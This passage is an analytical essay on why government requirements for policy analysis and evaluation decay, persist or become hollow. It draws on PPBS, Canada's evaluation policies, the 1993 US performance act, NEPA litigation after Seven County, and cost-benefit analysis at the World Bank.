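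Wildavsky, whose pessimism about self-evaluation underlies the cost argument, thought the system should not have been exported at all. Good policy analysis takes a great deal of time, talent and money, and he argued that most domestic agencies lacked the conditions that had allowed the Pentagon to make limited use of it. *Planning-Programming-Budgeting*, a volume of Senate hearings from 1967 and 1968, contains a similar argument about the State Department, USAID and the Peace Corps. Defence planners work years ahead, often with things they can count, whereas diplomats can seldom plan far ahead except in broad terms, and much of what matters to them cannot be measured.

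A later attempt at program budgeting by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which forecasts the weather and manages fisheries, suggests that civilian agencies' difficulties went beyond the short deadlines Johnson set in 1965. *NOAA's Resurrection of Program Budgeting* reports that the agency got clearer goals and better communication between its divisions, but that the system took considerable time and had little effect on how the agency divided its money and responsibilities. This is only one case, and the agency again lacked adequate resources for the work.

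All of these diagnoses concern the documents, but the thinking behind the documents may not have failed with them. Harlow (1973) came close to this position in *On the Decline and Possible Fall of Ppbs*. He argued that the system's supporters had been naive about politics and that it failed for exactly the reasons its early critics had given, but that its productive parts did not need the overall framework.

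### What survived the cancellation

Harry Havens, who spent ten years at the Bureau of the Budget and OMB before joining GAO in 1974, made the fullest case for this view. His *Looking Back at PPBS* (1977) separates the system's administrative process (the bulletins, plans, memoranda and crosswalks) from its analytical concept. The concept was that officials should work out what a programme costs and achieves, and what else the money could do, before deciding how much to spend on it.

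Havens agreed with most of the criticism of PPBS. Its managers had kept budget staff out, hinting broadly that they should stick to "counting beans", and so lost the help of the people who best understood how the government divided its money. But he thought people exaggerated when they said PPBS had died. Budget staff at OMB and in the agencies had learned that it was useful to demand explicit analysis of costs, benefits, trade-offs and effects in later years. After the instructions were gone, they "began doing it routinely" within the regular budget process. In his view, PPBS became effective partly because people had stopped treating it as special.

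He saw the same thing happening in Congress. The Congressional Budget Act of 1974 required five-year projections of the effects of budget decisions and provided for special studies of the choices Congress faced. Congress had come to want information similar to what PPBS provided, although it had not copied the system.

If Havens is right, PPBS is a case of substitution, though a count of Program Memoranda in 1971 would have made it look like a complete lapse.

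Havens gives no figures, and he had reasons to think well of analysis because he was describing the work of his own former colleagues and was the director of GAO's Program Analysis Division. GAO partly supports him, crediting PPBS with a lasting increase in the amount and quality of federal programme evaluation. But it also reports a consensus that none of the initiatives since 1950, including PPBS, had shifted the budget process from items of spending to results. Both findings can be true if staff did more analysis while politicians kept budgeting much as before.

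William Gorham, who had coordinated programmes at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, evidently did not expect the analysis to continue without a formal system. He told Congress in 1970 that PPBS was "absolutely right in concept" and needed more sustained support from Congress, the White House and the Bureau, though he expected it to need a new name.

An agency that ignores an OMB budget examiner's question about costs may get less money, so it has a good reason to answer even if no bulletin requires it to. Havens's account is therefore good evidence that analysis can outlast a formal requirement when its reader has that kind of leverage, but weaker evidence about analysis whose readers have none.

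The timing of the cancellation also casts doubt on this view. PPBS and two later reforms each ended soon after the president who introduced them left office, which fits the loss of a sponsor better than a judgement that nobody was using the analysis. PPBS ended two years after Johnson left. President Nixon's Management by Objectives, which made agencies set goals and track them, began in 1973 and ended soon after he resigned. President Carter introduced zero-base budgeting, which made agencies justify their programmes at several levels of funding rather than start from last year's total. The next administration rescinded it within seven months of taking office. GAO staff who reviewed 12 management initiatives from 1970 to 1980 observed that reforms need time and that most presidential ones had not had it, because executive branch leadership changed so quickly.

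A sponsor's departure cannot explain why some parts of zero-base budgeting lasted longer than others, though. OMB kept requiring agencies to rank their programmes until 1986 and to show three funding levels until 1994. GAO says zero-base budgeting demonstrated, among other things, that alternative funding levels are useful. This only partly supports the idea that useful parts last, because both parts were still compulsory.

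### Why the Pentagon kept it

The Defense Department kept PPBS after the civilian instructions were cancelled, and was still using a version of it in 2021. If analysis survives where decision-makers want it, one would expect it to survive there.

Hale attributes the system's survival largely to Melvin Laird, who became Secretary of Defense in 1969. Under McNamara, the Secretary's office had made most of the important choices. Laird gave the services spending limits and broad guidance and let them write their own budgets, which his staff then reviewed. Hale thinks this probably saved the system, because many later secretaries would not have wanted to make most of the budget decisions themselves. The change also gave the services a stake in a process that McNamara had used against them.

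Later reformers kept the system but changed the balance of power within it. Congress strengthened the role of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1986. Donald Rumsfeld moved some control back to the Secretary's office, and in 2003 the department added "Execution" to the system's name.

Hale credits the process with identifying what programmes cost, comparing costs with benefits over several years, exposing duplication and giving interested parties a hearing before a decision. He was the Pentagon's comptroller from 2009 to 2014, so he knows the system from the inside but is not a neutral judge of it. He also reports heavy criticism that officials spend a great deal of time collecting approvals and that the process is too slow for technologies that change quickly. Attempts to reduce the burden have mostly failed. A 1986 move to two-year budgets failed largely because the appropriations committees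 never passed one.

The survival of the analysis doesn't prove that it worked as its designers intended, either. Plans were supposed to determine budgets. Jones and McCaffery suggest that large swings in defence spending from the 1960s to the early 1990s often reversed that order, and that budget staff made choices that belonged to commanders and programme managers. The Pentagon clearly wanted a process for settling arguments about money, but it is harder to say how much it wanted the analysis inside that process.

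### Analysis for the sake of appearances

An organisation may also produce analysis because it looks bad without any, an old idea in organisational sociology that complicates the case for discretion. A legislator or donor can't easily judge whether a department makes good decisions, but can see whether it has a strategic plan, an evaluation unit and a collection of studies. Officials therefore have a reason to commission work they do not intend to use.

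This theory predicts that once analysis is no longer required, an organisation will continue it only as long as important outsiders expect to see it. How useful the analysis is to decision-makers would make little difference. The organisation could therefore keep producing useless studies and drop ones that are valuable to people it has no need to impress.

Zero-base budgeting shows how much required paperwork can go unused. In its first year, every agency submitted its forms on time. Together they prepared about 25,000 "decision packages", each describing an activity and what it could achieve at different levels of spending, and sent about 10,000 of them to OMB. One study estimated that paperwork grew by an average of 229 percent.

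The analysis often had little substance. Agencies were supposed to work out the lowest sensible level of funding for each activity, but many took an arbitrary percentage of the current budget, generally between 75 and 90 percent. In a study of several agencies, fewer than half of the packages contained figures for accomplishments, workload or unit costs. The Treasury saw little use in ranking interest on the national debt against its other spending, since it had to pay the interest anyway. Agencies came to believe that OMB was not using the results, and observers could identify few significant budget decisions that came from them.

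Agencies may have produced the packages only because the President had ordered them, not because they wanted to appear rational. Evidence for the theory would have to come from unread analysis that continued after nobody required it, and zero-base budgeting is not such a case. It is still a clear case of hollowing, which defenders of discretion expect from universal rules.

### Canada evaluates everything

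Canada adopted a universal evaluation rule and then studied the results. The federal government had evaluation policies from 1977, some requiring departments to evaluate every programme and others requiring them only to consider it. In 2006 Parliament required departments to review all continuing grant and contribution programmes every five years. In 2009 the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees spending, extended five-yearly evaluation to all direct programme spending. The rule excluded departments' internal services, time-limited programmes and most payments from statutory programmes.

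Every evaluation had to address the same five issues, including whether the programme was still needed and whether it was efficient. For the first four years, departments could start with the riskiest programmes, although the 2006 law still applied to grants. After that, they had to evaluate everything.

The policy also required an evaluation of itself. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Evaluation of the 2009 Policy on Evaluation*, carried out in 2013 and 2014, traced the use of 28 evaluations in ten departments, examined 24 further examples of programmes that were difficult to evaluate, and surveyed 115 programme managers and 153 evaluators. Half of the evaluation team came from outside the government. The other half worked for the office that ran the policy, and departments chose their own examples, so the results may be somewhat biased in the policy's favour.

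Large departments produced fewer evaluations, but these covered more spending. The number fell from 134 in 2008–09, the last year of the old policy, to 123 in 2012–13, while the average spending covered by each rose from C$44 million to C$78 million. Multiplying the number of evaluations by the average suggests that total spending covered rose by more than 60 percent, from about C$5.9 billion to C$9.6 billion, although departments had 8 percent less money for evaluation.

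They increased coverage partly by evaluating programmes in groups, which left less detail on each one. The larger studies helped senior managers notice patterns across a department, but some programme managers could no longer find enough about their own programme to improve it.

Much of what the team heard supports the case for discretion. Departments sometimes took evaluators off more important work to study small, low-risk programmes. One head of evaluation estimated that the policy and the 2006 law together determined up to 80 percent of the unit's plan. Some evaluations took place before a programme had any results to assess, and others when there was no decision to inform. In a few cases the government had already abolished or reorganised the programme. Evaluators reported spending less time on the special studies that senior managers wanted, much as in the example of the 50 programmes.

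The team also found cases in which people had misjudged what would be useful. Existing evaluations of Canada's memberships in international organisations had proved valuable. They examined what Canada gained from belonging and how well its departments worked together. Yet some officials saw no point in evaluating these memberships, because the fees were fixed and the findings could not change them. Some other programmes were first evaluated because of the rule, and their managers made improvements as a result. The team thought these programmes might never have been evaluated otherwise.

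Organisations also used evaluations more as more became available. In 2008–09, 74 percent of large organisations reported that they almost always considered evaluation results when they asked the Treasury Board for money. By 2012–13, 96 percent reported using all or almost all relevant evaluations for this purpose. The questions were worded differently, so the increase is only approximate. Treasury Board analysts said that before 2009 they had often had no evaluation to consult, but that they had since begun asking for one when a funding request arrived without it.

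The Canadian evidence suggests that a requirement can create demand for analysis, because people learn to use what they can count on having. The view that only unused analysis disappears treats that demand as fixed. The requirement was only one cause of the increased use. Spending reviews in the same years also made departments want more evidence, and evaluators attributed the increase more to committed senior managers than to universal coverage.

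### When the reader is outside the organisation

The main objection to leaving analysis to its users is that the people who decide whether to do it are often not the people who need it. Many of the people the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat consulted thought that the 2009 policy served the central agencies, which advise ministers on spending, at least as much as departments' own senior managers. Central agencies liked the five-year cycle because many programmes come up for renewal every five years, but 63 percent of evaluators would have preferred a different frequency.

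The survey of programme managers suggests what they might drop first. The table shows the percentage who found each of the five compulsory issues somewhat or very useful.

| Issue | For senior managers' decisions | For their own decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Continued need for the programme | 73 | 80 |
| Fit with government priorities | 75 | 79 |
| Fit with federal responsibilities | 73 | 78 |
| Achievement of expected outcomes | 87 | 87 |
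| Efficiency and economy | 68 | 75 |

Efficiency and economy came last in both columns, but central agencies wanted better information on them more than on any other subject. The differences are modest, and poor financial data weakened this part of many evaluations, which may have lowered the ratings. Still, managers free to choose would probably keep studying outcomes and be quicker to stop studying efficiency and economy, which the people financing them cared about.

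Whether analysis counts as unused depends on whose use is considered. Some deputy heads, the senior civil servants who run Canadian departments, supported universal coverage because it stopped problems from being "swept under the carpet". At the Pentagon, McNamara found his comparisons very useful, though the armed services had not asked for them.

A defender of discretion can reply that outsiders can ask for the analysis they need, as Treasury Board analysts did when they recommended that departments not seek funding without a recent evaluation. This works where the outsider controls the money and knows in time what to ask for. But the important discussions about renewing a programme often take place a year or more before the formal request. Central agencies complained that evaluations arrived too late to affect these discussions, so somebody has to start the work before the need for it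 is obvious.

Discretion also depends on knowing which programmes are safe to leave unevaluated. A minority of those consulted wanted to go back to choosing programmes by risk. The proposal came with a caution that the government might first need to evaluate every programme once to be sure it had judged the risks correctly.

### The looser policy of 2016

The evaluation team recommended more flexibility, and in July 2016 the Treasury Board replaced the 2009 rule with a broader Policy on Results. A new Results Division replaced the Centre of Excellence for Evaluation, which had overseen the old policy, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Evaluation in the Government of Canada*.

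Large departments now draw up a five-year evaluation plan every year. Faragone (2026) explains in *Treasury Board Policy on Results* that they can leave programmes out, but the plan must identify the spending they do not intend to evaluate and give the reasons. Small departments only have to consider each year what they need to evaluate. Many evaluations of grants and contributions are still compulsory. Every five years, each department commissions an impartial assessment of how well its evaluation staff are following the policy.

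A government review completed in 2024 found that both the availability and the use of information on results still needed to improve, and that small departments struggled to meet even the looser requirements. One might expect departments to have had plenty of useful evidence by then if discretion had let them concentrate on the evaluations they wanted. Faragone gives no count of evaluations before and after 2016, so it is unclear whether coverage fell or whether departments kept evaluating and their leaders paid little attention.

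In January 2026 the Secretariat was planning to loosen the policy further to save money. It proposed to require fewer evaluations of grants and to have evaluators help senior managers in other ways besides traditional evaluations. It also proposed to abolish the five-yearly assessments. Departments would have more freedom to decide what to evaluate, with one less independent check on how they use it.

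## The view that requirements last when outsiders can enforce them

Canada's January 2026 proposal would reduce the number of evaluations and abolish an independent check on evaluators. On a third view of why analysis lapses, losing the check matters more. An agency will keep producing analysis, even if it finds the work burdensome and its leaders never read the results, as long as outsiders can penalize it for skipping the work. In the inequality b + p·s ≥ c, the other two explanations focus on b and c, the official's own benefit and cost, while this one focuses on p, the chance of being caught, and s, the sanction.

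### Procedures as a means of political control

Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, American scholars of politics and economics, set out the theory behind this view in a 1987 article, *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control*. They argued that politicians write much of administrative law to keep control of policy after handing it to an agency. Passages collected in Wikisum's *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast*, a set of graduate students' notes, describe how procedures help them do this. Procedures make agencies gather and publish information that politicians need before they can threaten a sanction. They also shift some of the burden of enforcement from politicians to constituents and courts, and make it harder for an agency to adopt a policy that groups with procedural rights oppose.

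McCubbins, Noll and Weingast developed the argument further in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989). Congress passes a law for somebody's benefit and relies on an agency to carry it out. It could watch the agency itself, but investigations take up legislators' and their staff's time. Making it easy for the people who benefit from the law to notice disobedience and complain takes less effort. McCubbins and colleagues call these complaints "fire alarms". They work only if the agency believes that politicians will punish it, and it often has good reason to doubt this.

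A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose the strictness of a pollution policy runs from 0 to 10. The President would like 3, the Senate 5 and the House 7, and they pass a law that sets it at 5. If the agency then enforces the law at 4, the President prefers that to 5 and will veto any correction. The agency can choose any strictness between 3 and 7 without being overruled, because at least one of the three will prefer that policy to the original deal. If it enforces the law at 1, all three want a change, but the President would rather keep 1 than accept anything above 5. The new law will probably end up between 3 and 5, so even a successful correction is unlikely to restore the original bargain.

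Politicians therefore have a reason to constrain an agency before it acts. In 1977, for example, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to make the Environmental Protection Agency keep a fuller written record and explain the basis of its rules more clearly. If the theory is right, an analysis requirement will last as long as someone with power benefits from it, even if the agency doesn't.

The people who gain from a procedure may not be the ones Congress meant to help. Balla's *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examines a reform of how Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, pays doctors. The agency in charge invited public comments and responded more to doctors who expected lower fees than to the doctors the reform was supposed to help. This is evidence against the idea that Congress can use procedures to favour a chosen group. It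 is weaker evidence against the claim that requirements last when outsiders can enforce them, since a group that gets unexpected help from a procedure will defend it too.

### Courts and environmental impact statements

The environmental impact statement is the best-known American example of an analysis requirement that courts enforce. NEPA, the environmental law in force since 1970, requires agencies to prepare one before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The statement must cover the expected impact, any unavoidable harm and the alternatives. According to *Exceptions from NEPA* (1987), the report that accompanied the final bill directed every agency to comply unless an existing law expressly forbade it or made full compliance impossible.

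Detecting violations costs the government almost nothing because a project's opponents do the checking. After the agency publishes its statement, or its reasons for not writing one, they look for mistakes and can sue if they find any. As Waters (2026) explains in *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review*, judges generally ask whether the agency acted arbitrarily, meaning whether it properly considered the issues it had to address, and not whether they would have approved the project themselves. If the agency loses, the court can suspend the project or send the decision back for more work.

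Delay is the main punishment for the agency and the developer. An early ruling summarised in *Major NEPA Cases* held that delay was no excuse for cutting the review short, and that it was better to hold up a facility while its design could still change than to wait until correcting it had become impossibly expensive.

A group that wants to stop a pipeline can use a gap in the impact statement to do it, and will pay lawyers and scientists to find one, even if it doesn't value analysis for its own sake. The requirement therefore has many motivated enforcers. Johnson, Welti and Algya (2026), in *How NEPA Review Has Changed Since Seven County*, call NEPA the country's most litigated environmental law. Bressman, in *Procedures as Politics in Administrative Law*, suggests that the Supreme Court may have had a political purpose too, developing procedural rules partly to keep agencies close to what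 legislators wanted.

When courts examine the content of an analysis closely, an agency gains more by arguing that it never had to do one. Agencies responded in part by using categorical exclusions, which are classes of actions that an agency has decided in advance do not need a detailed review. In 1980 the Forest Service's list had five categories, including research and routine maintenance of existing roads. Moriarty, in a note in the *New York University Law Review*, argues that the service later used exclusions well beyond their original purpose, after the White House Council on Environmental Quality broadened the definition for political reasons.

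### White House review of regulations

A central reviewer can detect a missing analysis more reliably than a court, because the agency needs the reviewer's permission. In February 1981 President Reagan ordered agencies to write a cost-benefit analysis of each major regulation and to send the draft to OMB before publishing it. President Clinton replaced the order in 1993 but kept the review, which OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs carries out. If the analysis is missing or weak, the office can hold the regulation or return it, and an agency that has spent years on a regulation badly wants to avoid that.

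OMB also influences agencies through the budget, which Pasachoff (2017) argues in *The President's Budget as a Source of Agency Policy Control* may be its main source of power. Almost half of OMB's 435 employees worked in five offices that oversee agencies' spending. These offices decide what an agency may request from Congress and, once Congress has appropriated the money, how much the agency can spend and when. An agency that quarrels with OMB over a regulation will therefore soon need OMB's approval for its budget requests and spending.

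Regulatory review is evidence against the view that only statutes last. Congress created the reviewing office by statute, but agencies' general duty to send it a cost-benefit analysis rests on a presidential order. Any president since 1981 could have withdrawn that order, but presidents of both parties have kept it, probably because it helps them control their own agencies, which is what we would expect if the enforcement view is right.

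A requirement that survives for this reason depends on what the president wants from it. An early sign of this appeared at the reviewing office, which Congress set up in 1980 to manage government information and reduce paperwork. The Reagan administration concentrated the office's staff on paperwork and regulations, and GAO found in 1983 that statistical policy and records management were getting as little attention as before the 1980 law.

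The reviewer can also excuse an agency from the analysis. The presidential orders state that they create no right anyone can enforce in court, so an outsider cannot use them to insist on the analysis when the White House wants a regulation quickly. Outsiders also have difficulty seeing what OMB has asked for. Pasachoff complains that its budget staff work largely in secret, and that the public never learns what an agency originally requested or when a policy changed at OMB's insistence.

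### Congress and the 1993 performance act

Congress made itself the enforcer of the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993. The act requires strategic plans, yearly goals, and the annual reports on results that took up so much of USAID's time. Congress also required agencies to consult its members, which the designers of PPBS had not done. It phased the act in over seven years, with the first strategic plans due in 1997 and the first performance reports in 2000.

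The Congressional Research Service's *Government Performance and Results Act* (2004) describes how Congress policed agencies' plans. Congressional leaders reviewed the strategic plans in 1997 and wrote to OMB with their expectations for the annual plans. When the annual plans arrived in 1998, House leaders called them "disappointing". GAO then read 35 of them and found that 60 percent did not explain how agencies would divide their money to achieve their goals. In May 1999, Senate committee chairmen wrote to the heads of 24 major agencies to ask for a closer link between goals and funding. Congress was also writing performance requirements into other laws. The Congressional Research Service counted 14 public laws with such provisions in 1995 and 1996, and 42 in 1999 and 2000.

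The sanctions were mostly critical letters, hearings and bad publicity. They got agencies to write the documents but were much less effective at getting anyone to use them. Senator Fred Thompson, who chaired one of the committees, reported in 2000 that most of the first performance reports did not inform Congress and the public about how well agencies were doing. In 2001 GAO found that most federal managers largely ignored performance information when allocating resources. A House subcommittee chairman warned the following year that the act would remain "largely a paper exercise" until somebody connected results to funding. Congress could not check whether a plan had changed a decision as easily as it could check whether the plan had arrived.

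GAO kept monitoring the act for Congress even when committees changed chairmen. After Congress updated the act in 2010, GAO tracked its recommendations on how OMB and the agencies were carrying it out. By July 2021, OMB and the agencies had implemented 82 of the 106 recommendations GAO had made since 2012.

### Twelve initiatives of the 1970s

GAO's 1983 study of management initiatives allows a rough comparison between statutory and non-statutory requirements. GAO staff chose 12 initiatives that began between 1970 and 1980, traced them through published reports and OMB's files, and asked 13 current and former officials to comment. Some of the initiatives were reorganisations or advisory groups, but several required agencies to submit plans or reports.

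| Initiative | Start | Position in 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Circular A-44, annual reports on management improvement | May 1972 | Reports ended July 1973 |
| Management by Objectives | April 1973 | Effectively dead by August 1974 |
| Under Secretaries' Group, in an expanded role | April 1973 | Regular meetings ended July 1975 |
| Productivity measurement | June 1973 | No central leadership |
| Procurement reform (statute) | August 1974 | Active |
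| Presidential Management Initiatives | July 1976 | Reports ended March 1977 |
| President's Reorganization Project | Early 1977 | Expired in 1980 |
| Civil Service Reform Act (statute) | January 1979 | Active |
| Circular A-117, management improvement and evaluation | March 1979 | Many agencies no longer reporting |
| President's Management Improvement Council | September 1979 | Ended December 1980 |
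| Inspectors general (several statutes) | 1976 to 1982 | Active |
| Paperwork Reduction Act (statute) | December 1980 | Active |

Only four were still on the government's agenda, and all four had a basis in legislation. GAO called this perhaps its most significant finding.

Like PPBS, the presidential initiatives usually ended when the people behind them left or lost interest. President Ford's administration launched the Presidential Management Initiatives in July 1976 and required agencies to submit their first reports within a month and monthly reports after that. Ford lost the election in November. Two weeks later, his OMB director issued a circular to make the process permanent, but President Carter's team cancelled its reporting requirements in less than four months.

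Circular A-117 fell out of use without being cancelled. Its only specific requirement was an annual update on the staff each agency assigned to management improvement and evaluation, with the names of the officials in charge. Agencies called this useless red tape, and more and more of them stopped reporting. OMB tacitly agreed. The circular was still technically in force in January 1983, when a group of officials recommended withdrawing it.

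GAO thought that legislation helped because it continued from one president to the next and gave Congress a reason to keep checking. The debate needed to pass a law could also win a reform more supporters. Continuity and dedicated staff also seemed to help. Projects on procurement, travel and debt collection had long-serving career staff, while the productivity work and the OMB circulars did not have enough people. Presidential attention was less reliable. Carter gave his Reorganization Project a good deal of attention, but it still expired without an announcement.

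The comparison probably overstates how much a statute helps a reform last. The Paperwork Reduction Act was less than three years old when GAO wrote, and the Civil Service Reform Act less than five, though most of the presidential initiatives had ended by that age. Congress may also legislate mainly on subjects that already have determined supporters, who would have kept a reform going some other way.

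GAO's own history includes a statute that failed when those with power had little interest in the work it required. In 1975 Congress put a new national centre in charge of helping federal agencies measure and improve their productivity. The centre focused mainly on private companies and spent less than 5 percent of its money on the federal government. It had little support from OMB or Congress, and its authorisation ran out in 1978.

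### The budget office withdraws its guidance

Agencies carried out the 1993 act by following Part 6 of Circular A-11, OMB's manual on plans, goals and performance reports. On 23 December 2020, four weeks before the end of President Trump's first term, OMB deleted Part 6. Federal News Network reported the deletion as the suspension of a requirement.

OMB could not suspend the act itself. Three weeks later its director, Russell Vought, told agencies in a memorandum to keep following the statute and existing deadlines. Vought (2021), in *Implementation of Performance Management Statutes*, defended the deletion by arguing that only unused analysis would be lost. He wrote that there was "scant evidence of benefit" for the time agencies spent, and that Congress and the public had long ignored the results. He wanted fewer goals, including no more than two top priorities for each agency.

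A former OMB official told Federal News Network that the process had become "an empty exercise" because OMB and Congress did not hold the discussions it was meant to inform. Don Moynihan, a professor of public policy at Georgetown University, disagreed. His research found that the act led managers to use data more purposefully than earlier presidents' management agendas had. He thought the timing looked like an attempt to obstruct the next administration.

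The deletion lasted three months. On 24 March 2021, under President Biden, OMB's acting director restored Part 6 in full. Fairweather (2021), in *Update to Implementation of Performance Management Statutes*, wrote that its removal had threatened to disrupt planning across the government, and gave agencies until 4 June to submit draft objectives. According to Nextgov's *OMB Restores Agency CX Guidance Eliminated Under Trump* (2021), an OMB official said that agencies had been "clear, and unanimous" in wanting the old framework back. She worked for the administration that restored it, but her claim is plausible because agencies still had to comply, and losing the instructions had made that harder.

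The statute clearly mattered, because it gave the new administration a duty it could revive. It is less clear that enforcement mattered, because an election, not a punishment from Congress, brought the guidance back. The gap was also too short to show whether agencies would have stopped planning, especially since everyone knew a new president was about to take over.

By 2025 Vought was running OMB again, and this time he kept Part 6. OMB's *Section 200—Overview* (2025) shortens and reorganises the guidance but applies it to more of the government, including independent regulatory agencies. He may have found that a system of goals is useful to a White House that wants agencies to follow its priorities. But GAO's 2026 findings on the annual progress reviews show that compliance is still incomplete.

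### The Supreme Court narrows environmental review

The Supreme Court weakened the enforcement of environmental review on 29 May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case was about a proposed 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. A federal board had approved the railway after writing an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court found the statement inadequate, partly because it did not fully examine the extra drilling and refining that the railway might encourage.

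The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that judges must give agencies substantial deference on the scope and detail of an impact statement, and that an agency does not have to study the effects of separate projects. It added that a flaw in the statement does not necessarily invalidate the approval. In terms of the inequality, the ruling reduced both the chance that an agency would lose in court over a thin statement and the penalty if it did.

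After the executive branch withdrew its detailed NEPA rules, challengers also had fewer specific duties to cite. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves gas pipelines and export terminals, later changed one of its own analysis requirements. Waters reports that the commission cited both the ruling and the earlier rule changes.

Lower courts now defer more to agencies on the content of reviews. In August 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected 11 claims against a gas export terminal in Louisiana. Turner's opinion piece *The D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals Got It Right for A Change*, which welcomes the decision, quotes the court as saying that "the era of searching NEPA review is over".

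Judges have been less willing to let agencies avoid review altogether. In October 2026 a federal court in Washington issued a preliminary ruling that halted work on a public golf course the government planned to redesign. The government had split the job into two projects and claimed a categorical exclusion for each. It had already used an exclusion to dump more than 30,000 cubic yards of soil there from the demolition of the White House's East Wing. Lowenstein Sandler's *NEPA Deference Under Seven County Has Its Limits* (2026) explains that the judge thought the new deference probably did not cover exclusions, because whether one applies is a legal question.

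A judge in Colorado was similarly strict about an emergency waiver. Owens (2026) reports in *Judge Blocks Nebraska Power Permit's Emergency Use* that the court partly blocked approval of a 226-mile power line because a wildlife agency had bypassed environmental and cultural consultations without proving there was an emergency. Another case, argued in October 2026, will test whether renewing a hazardous-waste permit requires any environmental review.

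If courts keep to this distinction, hollowing is more likely than a lapse, because an agency that writes no statement can still lose in court, while one that writes a thin statement is much less likely to. There is little evidence on either so far. Goldberg (2026), in *Seven County's Legacy Still Unwritten A Year Later*, found that the ruling's effect on development was not yet visible because businesses had been too cautious about new projects. Congress may also change the rules again. A Senate bill would send more challenges straight to appeals courts, although lawyers quoted in Law360's *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push* doubt that this would always speed them up.

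### Defensive documents and changing enforcers

Critics of enforcement say it produces documents written for judges. A court can punish an agency for omitting something but has little reason to punish it for including too much. Suppose an extra chapter costs $50,000 and reduces the chance of losing a lawsuit by 5 percentage points. If losing would cause delays costing $2 million, the chapter saves an expected $100,000, and the agency should add it even if nobody learns anything from it. By 1975 some agencies were filing impact statements for nearly every project, however minor, which took staff away from the projects that could do serious damage.

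The railway in Utah suggests that defensive writing may not work, since 3,600 pages did not satisfy the appeals court. The length of a statement alone is poor evidence of padding, because a large project can have many effects. But the incentive to pad is real, so high coverage under a strict enforcer doesn't prove that the analysis is good. Strict enforcement also helped turn people against the requirement. Turner complains that opponents could find one gap in the paperwork and add two years to a project, and the Supreme Court had similar concerns about delay when it told judges to defer.

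Elections also change who the enforcers are. OMB deleted its performance guidance under one president and restored it under the next. The congressional leaders who energetically pursued the 1993 act in the late 1990s were Republicans examining a Democratic president's agencies, and some people saw the act as a way to "downsize government". Their successors had less to gain from criticising a president of their own party. Courts change more slowly because judges serve for life, but a few appointments to the Supreme Court can change what every lower court enforces.

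Elections affect a requirement less when private parties can enforce it. President Trump had personally announced plans for the Washington golf course, so OMB had no obvious reason to object to the missing review. His party also controlled Congress. But the D.C. Preservation League, a local heritage group, could sue without permission from OMB or Congress.

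## Requirements that decayed while still in force

A heritage group could stop work on the Washington golf course because NEPA was still in force and a judge was willing to apply it. Other requirements also remain in force in full, but the organisations bound by them have stopped doing much of the required work. Nobody repealed these duties or made them optional, so any fall in coverage must have another cause, which makes them a good test of the three explanations.

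| Question | Analysis burdens its producers | Only unused analysis disappears | Outsiders must enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can coverage fall without a change to the rule? | Yes, if the work gets harder or officials stop expecting a sanction | Yes, if decision-makers have no use for the work | Yes, if nobody outside penalises omissions |
| Was the lost analysis worthless? | Not necessarily | Yes, or nearly | Not necessarily |
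| Does an outside enforcer make the difference? | It helps, but costs matter too | Not for analysis that decision-makers rely on | Yes |

On all three views, a requirement can decay while it is still in force. The views differ on what goes missing and who could have prevented it. If the cost argument is right, officials will also drop analysis sooner when it is difficult or embarrassing.

### Cost-benefit analysis at the World Bank

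The World Bank lends to the governments of poorer countries for projects such as roads, schools and power stations. Since the early 1970s it has used cost-benefit analysis to check that a project will leave the borrowing country better off. A country that borrows at commercial rates for a project whose costs exceed its benefits becomes poorer, because it still has to repay the loan.

The 1994 version of the policy set two conditions, with future amounts discounted to their present value. A project's expected benefits had to at least equal its costs, and its net benefits had to be at least as large as those of any alternative it would rule out. Staff could omit the calculation only if they could not measure the benefits in money. They then had to use cost-effectiveness analysis to show that the project was the cheapest way of reaching its goal.

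In practice the Bank accepted an economic rate of return, the discount rate at which a project's benefits equal its costs. If a country spends $100 million on an irrigation scheme and gains $115 million a year later, the rate of return is 15 percent. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the gain is worth about $104.5 million today, so the scheme passes because its benefits exceed its costs by about $4.5 million.

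*Cost-Benefit Analysis in World Bank Projects* (World Bank, 2010), a study by the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, used an estimated rate of return as a sign that staff had done a cost-benefit analysis. The share of projects with an estimate fell from 70 percent in the early 1970s to 25 percent in the early 2000s. Another part of the study gives the later figure as about 30 percent, which is still a fall of more than half. The measure misses projects that used cost-effectiveness analysis instead, but few others, because projects with a cost-benefit analysis almost always reported a rate of return.

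### Where the fall came from

Practice differed sharply between sectors. The table shows each sector's share of the projects that closed in each of two periods, and how often its projects had a rate of return at the start.

| Sector | Share of projects, 1975–79 (%) | Share of projects, 2003–07 (%) | With a rate of return at the start, 1970–2008 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 27 | 10 | 58 |
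| Agriculture and rural development | 27 | 16 | 48 |
| Energy and mining | 16 | 7 | 43 |
| Water | 4 | 6 | 37 |
| Urban development | 2 | 6 | 32 |
| Environment | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| Finance and private sector | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Social protection | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Education | 8 | 11 | 1 |
| Health, nutrition and population | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Public sector governance | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Other | 6 | 4 | 13 |

The first five sectors did most of the analysis. They made up 74 percent of the projects that closed in the late 1970s, but only 46 percent in 2003–07. Overall coverage is the sum, over sectors, of each sector's share of projects multiplied by its own coverage rate:

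**coverage = (share of the five sectors × their rate) + (share of all other sectors × their rate)**

The evaluators applied this to projects that closed in 1975 and 2007.

| | 1975 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of projects in the five sectors | 86% (56 of 65) | 44% (85 of 194) |
| Coverage in the five sectors | 79% (44 of 56) | 61% (52 of 85) |
| Coverage in other sectors | 0% (0 of 9) | 6% (7 of 109) |
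| Overall coverage | 68% (44 of 65) | 30% (59 of 194) |

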